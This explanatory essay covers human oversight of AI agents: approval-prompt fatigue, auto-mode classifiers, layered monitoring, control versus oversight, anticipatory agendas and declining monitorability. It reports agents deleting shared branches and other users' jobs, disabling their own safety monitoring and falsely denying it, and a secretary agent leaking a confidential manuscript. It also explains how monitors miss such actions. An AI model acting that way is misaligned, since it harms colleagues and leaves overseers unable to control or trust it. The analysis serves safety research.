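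Experienced developers also take shortcuts. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the coding task above, neither shortcut would have revealed what "clean" deletes, because the plan might not have mentioned the command and the tests would not have covered the Makefile.

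### Prompts per hour and alarms per hour

Anthropic says developers faced "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from its approval prompts. The process industry's alarm guidance gives a rough idea of whether anyone can make that many decisions well. The agent figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | Requests in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Plant in normal running, very likely acceptable | Fewer than 1 |
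| Agents that send 200 prompts over an eight-hour day | About 4 |
| Plant just after an upset, manageable | Fewer than 10 |
| An agent that asks every 30 seconds | 20 |
| Three such agents at once | 60 |

A user with 200 prompts a day receives about four times as many requests as is acceptable under the guidance for normal operation. Answering them at one minute each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of the working day, using up much of the time saved by the agent.

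Comparing approval prompts with plant alarms is unfair to agents in one respect, because a plant keeps running while the operator reads an alarm, but an agent waits for an answer. A backlog of prompts therefore delays the work but does not allow an accident. However, the user can clear the backlog by approving everything. An alarm also usually means that something is wrong, whereas nearly all prompts concern harmless actions.

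If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who got 200 prompts a day would see a dangerous one about every five working days, or 50 in a working year. If they caught 13.6% of these, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about seven and approve the other 43. They might catch even fewer after four days of approving harmless commands.

Asking less often would help if the agent asked about the right actions. When Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a user with 200 actions to approve each day would have one or two that needed attention. However, the 0.8% is Claude's own estimate, and the Makefile example shows that irreversible actions can be hard to identify, since the command alone doesn't reveal whether it deletes temporary files or the entire project.

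### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose their skills when a machine does the work. Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become less able to supervise an agent the longer they do it.

Their argument starts with the reasons for supervising agents while they work. Testing cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and reading the final output misses many errors. Someone therefore has to follow the agent in real time, keeping track of its goal, its plan, the tools it has used and their results. Most people cannot keep up with all this, so they fall back on quick judgements. As they write less code, they also lose some of the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake, and newcomers may never acquire it.

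Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers can use people's responses to train the next model. Suppose tired users approve a plan more readily if it comes with a short, confident summary. A developer who treats approval as a sign of success may then train the model, even unintentionally, to write such summaries, which make mistakes harder to notice and lead to more approvals. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened.

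Their argument has stronger evidence for short-term fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, far too quickly for their programming ability to have faded. Much of the evidence on skills comes from people who used AI for other work. One cited study, for example, measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study provides little evidence about whether approving code changes for years weakens a programmer's judgement, though it is plausible that it does.

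### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for developers and employers. In the coding task, the agent's developer could make the user write down which files should change before seeing the proposed command. The harness could prompt the user to state what assumption the approval depends on, or offer several commands so that the user has to think about how they differ. It could also batch related edits so that the user reviews a finished piece of work instead of 20 fragments.

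Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have programmers regularly write code without AI, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. They could also plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them, and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a canary test, and the company learned far more from it than from the approval rate. But as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, such tests also put employees under surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge their performance.

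Mitchell and colleagues also want an agent's overseer to be someone who does not benefit from its output, which would rule out the user. A hospital or bank could pay a second person to oversee its riskiest tasks, but a freelance programmer usually could not. Mitchell and colleagues took their remedies from research on other kinds of automation and have not tested them together on agents. They note early evidence that people dislike designs that make them rely less on AI, so a company that adopts these designs may lose customers.

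Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic's data give some support to the view that users will adapt, because experienced users did change how they supervised agents. But the study did not measure whether those users caught more mistakes.

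Better tools are another possible answer. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept it, but argue that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display can relieve the tiredness of a long session. This seems right for long accounts of an agent's reasoning. It is less convincing for the Makefile, where a prompt listing the folders about to be deleted would give the user information that rest or training could not.

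A third group thinks human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this will happen, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training on human preferences cannot solve the problem if the people giving those preferences have stopped paying attention. With better-behaved models, fewer approval prompts would be for dangerous actions, but those that remained would be harder to spot among the harmless ones.

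### Instructions taken as permission

Even an attentive user may have trouble if the agent misunderstands what an instruction covers. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of such incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

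An approval prompt could have stopped this if the user had noticed that the command named the shared server. But the user might not have known whose branches they were. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a delegated task often affects people other than the person who delegated it. A colleague who lost work here would not have been asked for approval.

In another example, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager" because they are trying to help but take more initiative than the user intended.

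OpenAI reported more serious cases in October 2026. In two of them, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

In these incidents, it is hard to separate giving an instruction from giving permission. A user who approves a specific command has at least had a chance to see it, whereas an instruction such as "clean up" leaves the agent to decide what it covers, unless someone has set limits beforehand.

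## Setting limits in advance and leaving the watching to software, 2025 to 2026

Developers relied more on such limits as agents took on longer jobs. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026 that task length had risen to as much as 27 hours for public models, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person, but some do run that long. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, work by Claude Code that lasted several days, and teams of agents that built large programs in parallel.

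Approval prompts work badly for long unattended jobs because the agent has to wait for each answer. If a developer starts a job at six in the evening and leaves, and the first prompt appears at ten past, the agent waits until the developer returns in the morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the same problem with the default prompts, under which a user "can't kick off a large task and walk away". Developers now usually replace the prompts with a combination of limits that people set before the agent starts and a second model that checks what it does while they are away.

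### Limits set before the agent starts

Permissions determine which tools and data an agent may use, and a sandbox confines it to an isolated environment. A budget limits how much money or time it can use, or how many actions it can take. A stopping condition specifies when it has to hand the job back, for example when a test fails for a reason unrelated to the task.

In the earlier coding task, the user could not tell what `make clean && make` would delete. If the agent works on a copy of the project in a sandbox, a `clean` step that deletes the wrong files affects only the copy, so the user doesn't have to read the Makefile or be present while the command runs.

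Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer, such as booking a meeting, breaks the isolation.

Luo and Leon-Garcia propose writing all the limits into one specification, which they call a "behavioral envelope". It lists what the agents may do, how far they may reorganise the application, and where they must pause for a person. Separate software enforces the limits, so they do not depend on an agent's self-restraint. People still approve some actions, but the designer chooses which ones in advance.

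Setting limits in advance still requires someone to foresee what could go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly treats sandboxes as one layer of protection, used mainly during research, and adds close monitoring once staff start to use a model.

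### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of the approving to another model. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same default for most Claude apps. The system handles each action the agent proposes as follows:

1. If the action cannot change anything, such as reading a file, it goes ahead. So does an action that the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
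2. If the action edits a file inside the project, it also goes ahead, because the user can review the change later and undo it.
3. Anything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow it. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
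5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. If it is running without a screen, it shuts the agent down.

The user decides which websites, storage and company services the classifier treats as trusted. By default, only the project itself is trusted. The user can also edit a list of more than 20 rules about what to block, and their exceptions. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, even if the user asks, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

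For most actions, control has moved from level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine needs a person's approval to act, to about level 7, where it acts and then reports to the person. Sometimes nobody is there to read the report. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose unattended jobs compile daily notes from several work tools. At the same firm, about 10% of recent sessions included a blocked action.

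The classifier has to work out what the user has authorised, the same problem that caused the "clean up old branches" incident. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, or about one in 250.

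In the experiment, the 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is strong evidence against keeping the old prompts as a backup, at least for people who review them as those testers did.

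The experiment is much weaker evidence about careful experts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm.

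### Four layers before a person

OpenAI puts more software between the agent and the person. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes how the company monitors its own agents, lists four automated layers that come before human response. Probes first read signals inside the model. A second model then reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent looks into it further, and a final layer carries out an automated investigation.

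The stated purpose is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. Responders start with a case that software has selected and investigated, so they don't have to read thousands of harmless actions. But they depend on the software for both the alarm and much of the evidence, as the Patriot crews of 2003 depended on a label. People also design tests of the monitors and decide whether to pause a model, as OpenAI did with the one that failed in new ways.

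### Control or oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, two words often used interchangeably in laws and by companies. Control happens before or during an action and prevents a failure. They define it, borrowing from research on company boards, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and serves to detect failures, repair them and discourage future ones. A person can also watch in real time, but this prevents a failure only if it leads to an act of control, such as pressing stop.

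They suggest a rough measure for cases where nothing better exists:

$$\text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}$$

Suppose a monitor checks 90% of an agent's actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones among them, and people stop or reverse half of those. The system then stops or reverses 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the harmful actions. If it instead holds every action until the monitor has checked it, so that a harmful payment is blocked rather than discovered an hour later, the last factor rises to 1 and the total to 72%.

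By these definitions, the current products divide the work roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Control by people | Role of the software | Oversight by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with prompts | Approve or refuse each command | Holds the command until the user answers | Review the finished work |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Set the rules, and decide after repeated blocks | Allows or blocks each action | Review the finished work |
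| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Respond to escalated cases, and pause a model | Detects and investigates | Audit traffic and test the monitors |

In auto mode, software exercises most of the control. The user controls the agent mainly through the rules, much as a commander controls a sensor-fused shell through the target description and the search area. OpenAI's monitoring is oversight that can lead to control if a responder acts in time.

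Companies have some freedom to describe the same physical arrangement as either human control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector at the end of a production line. If the inspector counts as part of the production system, the system has human control; otherwise, the inspector is overseeing it from outside. A claim of "human control" therefore means little unless the company also says what the person can stop and how quickly.

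Manheim and Homewood doubt that limits set in advance can be enough for open-ended agents. Engineers can leave a car's fuel injection to automatic control because they can specify every relevant situation. They cannot do this when the context changes or nobody has restricted what the system may do. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time review does not solve this problem for software, because even the people developing a complex program often don't understand the effects of a change.

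### A secretary agent's week

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the fullest account of what people should do in advance. They argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may reveal harm only after many small actions have added up. They therefore want people to do most of their supervising before the agent acts, then revise their instructions after seeing the results. They call this anticipatory oversight, although Manheim and Homewood would class much of it as control.

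Its central document is the normative agenda, in which the person delegating the work, the principal, sets the conditions for it. One example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. The agenda would state the agent's purposes, such as keeping correspondence moving, and the limits of its authority, such as no access to the group's budget. It would list considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the principal's duty to students. It would also set escalation triggers for when the agent should ask the principal, such as a second refusal to the same student in one week.

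Baum and colleagues call the considerations distal reasons, by which they mean the plans, values and duties behind many separate actions. A proximal reason, such as Tuesday at three being taken, concerns one action. A self-driving car can brake and give way correctly, for good proximal reasons, and still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues present the agenda as a way to meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for distal reasons, so the agent's behaviour should change when the agenda does.

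They divide the work into three phases, which correspond to the five functions of Sheridan's supervisor. Specification covers planning and instructing. Runtime is where monitoring and intervening would take place, and inspection is where the principal learns. In the secretary's case, a week might go like this:

1. **Specification.** On Monday the principal writes an agenda that covers the usual jobs but forgets to mention supervision.
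2. **Runtime.** The agent declines meetings for sensible reasons. The slot is taken, the sender is unfamiliar or the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen researchers, each of whom had a plausible reason to see it.
3. **Inspection.** On Friday the principal looks at the week as a whole, and finds that students have lost their supervision and a confidential paper is circulating widely. The principal adds both points to the agenda, and the next week starts from the new version.

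Approval prompts might not have helped here, because each refusal looked reasonable on its own. But by the Friday review, nobody could take the manuscript back. The method works best when early mistakes do little harm, or when the principal can first try out the agenda in a simulation, as Baum and colleagues suggest.

They don't expect anyone to write a complete set of rules. A principal may let the agent decline unsolicited press requests, for example, and then get one from an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. The agenda therefore has to give the agent reasons to weigh against each other. Much of the agenda comes from the principal's roles as supervisor, colleague and grant recipient, which can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

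An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list training, built-in restrictions, and outside barriers such as sandboxes as ways to do this. The system also has to produce records that the principal can realistically read, and apply any changes to the agenda before the next review. If a high-risk agent cannot meet these requirements, they say, people should postpone using it.

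### Four failures, and who has to answer

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail:

| Failure | What it could look like for the secretary | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out supervision | The principal |
| Translation | The system reduces "protect time for students" to a ban on all other meetings | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent sends out a manuscript although the agenda forbids it | The provider |
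| Inspection | The principal skips the Friday review, or the records are unreadable | The principal in the first case, the provider in the second |

Harm can also occur without any of these failures. Suppose the agenda was adequate and the reviews were careful, but a confidential draft leaked through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal still has to answer for the leak. They call this strict moral answerability, borrowing "strict" from legal offences that require neither intent nor negligence.

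Answering, in their sense, means giving reasons and does not imply blame. The principal might justify what happened by showing that the agent did nothing wrong, or concede that the agenda had a gap but offer an excuse, such as ignorance that no reasonable person could have avoided. Blame is appropriate only if the principal can do neither. The student who lost supervision is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent made its choices.

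The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people are answerable for an action only if they had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that the opportunity can come before the situation arises. The principal had it when writing the agenda and at every revision. Baum and colleagues also argue that the principal and the provider can both be fully answerable for one incident, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to divide up.

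This ensures that someone always owes an explanation, which improves on a system where everyone can blame the machine. It could also turn the principal into Elish's moral crumple zone. An employee may have to use an agent they did not choose, under rules their employer wrote, and an employer looking for someone to discipline may ignore the difference between owing an explanation and being at fault. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that outside rules constrain principals, and they leave the question of compensation open. Their account covers only a single human principal and does not yet extend to institutions or to the teams of agents that now work on large programs.

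### The objection that this is an illusion of control

Anticipatory oversight produces a lot of paperwork. An organisation could write an agenda, file weekly inspection records and satisfy its auditors without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues take this objection seriously and concede that their framework does not prevent such an outcome.

They reply that the framework makes the pretence easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a checklist, as does a review of a whole week's decisions from a signature on a log. The principal also remains answerable for harm even if the paperwork was in order.

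The last point gives principals a motive to take the work seriously, but the first two rely on someone reading the documents critically. The tracking condition suggests a better test. The principal could move student supervision to the top of the agenda and see whether the next week's refusals change. If they don't, the agenda isn't controlling anything. Baum and colleagues' account is philosophical and includes no trial with real users, so it is unknown whether busy people would keep up the inspections. Experience with approval prompts gives some reason to doubt they would, although one review a week is far less work than 200 prompts a day.

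### When software becomes harder to watch

Both companies' systems, and many of the escalation triggers in an agenda, rely on software to detect problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor that detects a problem can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one frontier agent to monitor another has become typical.

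The institute, which tests frontier models before their release, warned in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This is a particular problem for a person who sees only what the software escalates, because fewer alerts could mean either better behaviour or worse monitoring. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions a month and the monitor catches 90. If its detection rate falls to 60%, the person sees 60 cases. The person would also see about 60 if the monitor still caught 90% but the agents attempted only 67.

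Testers can measure detection separately from how often agents misbehave by planting problems with known answers, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for human reviewers. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Such tests cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.
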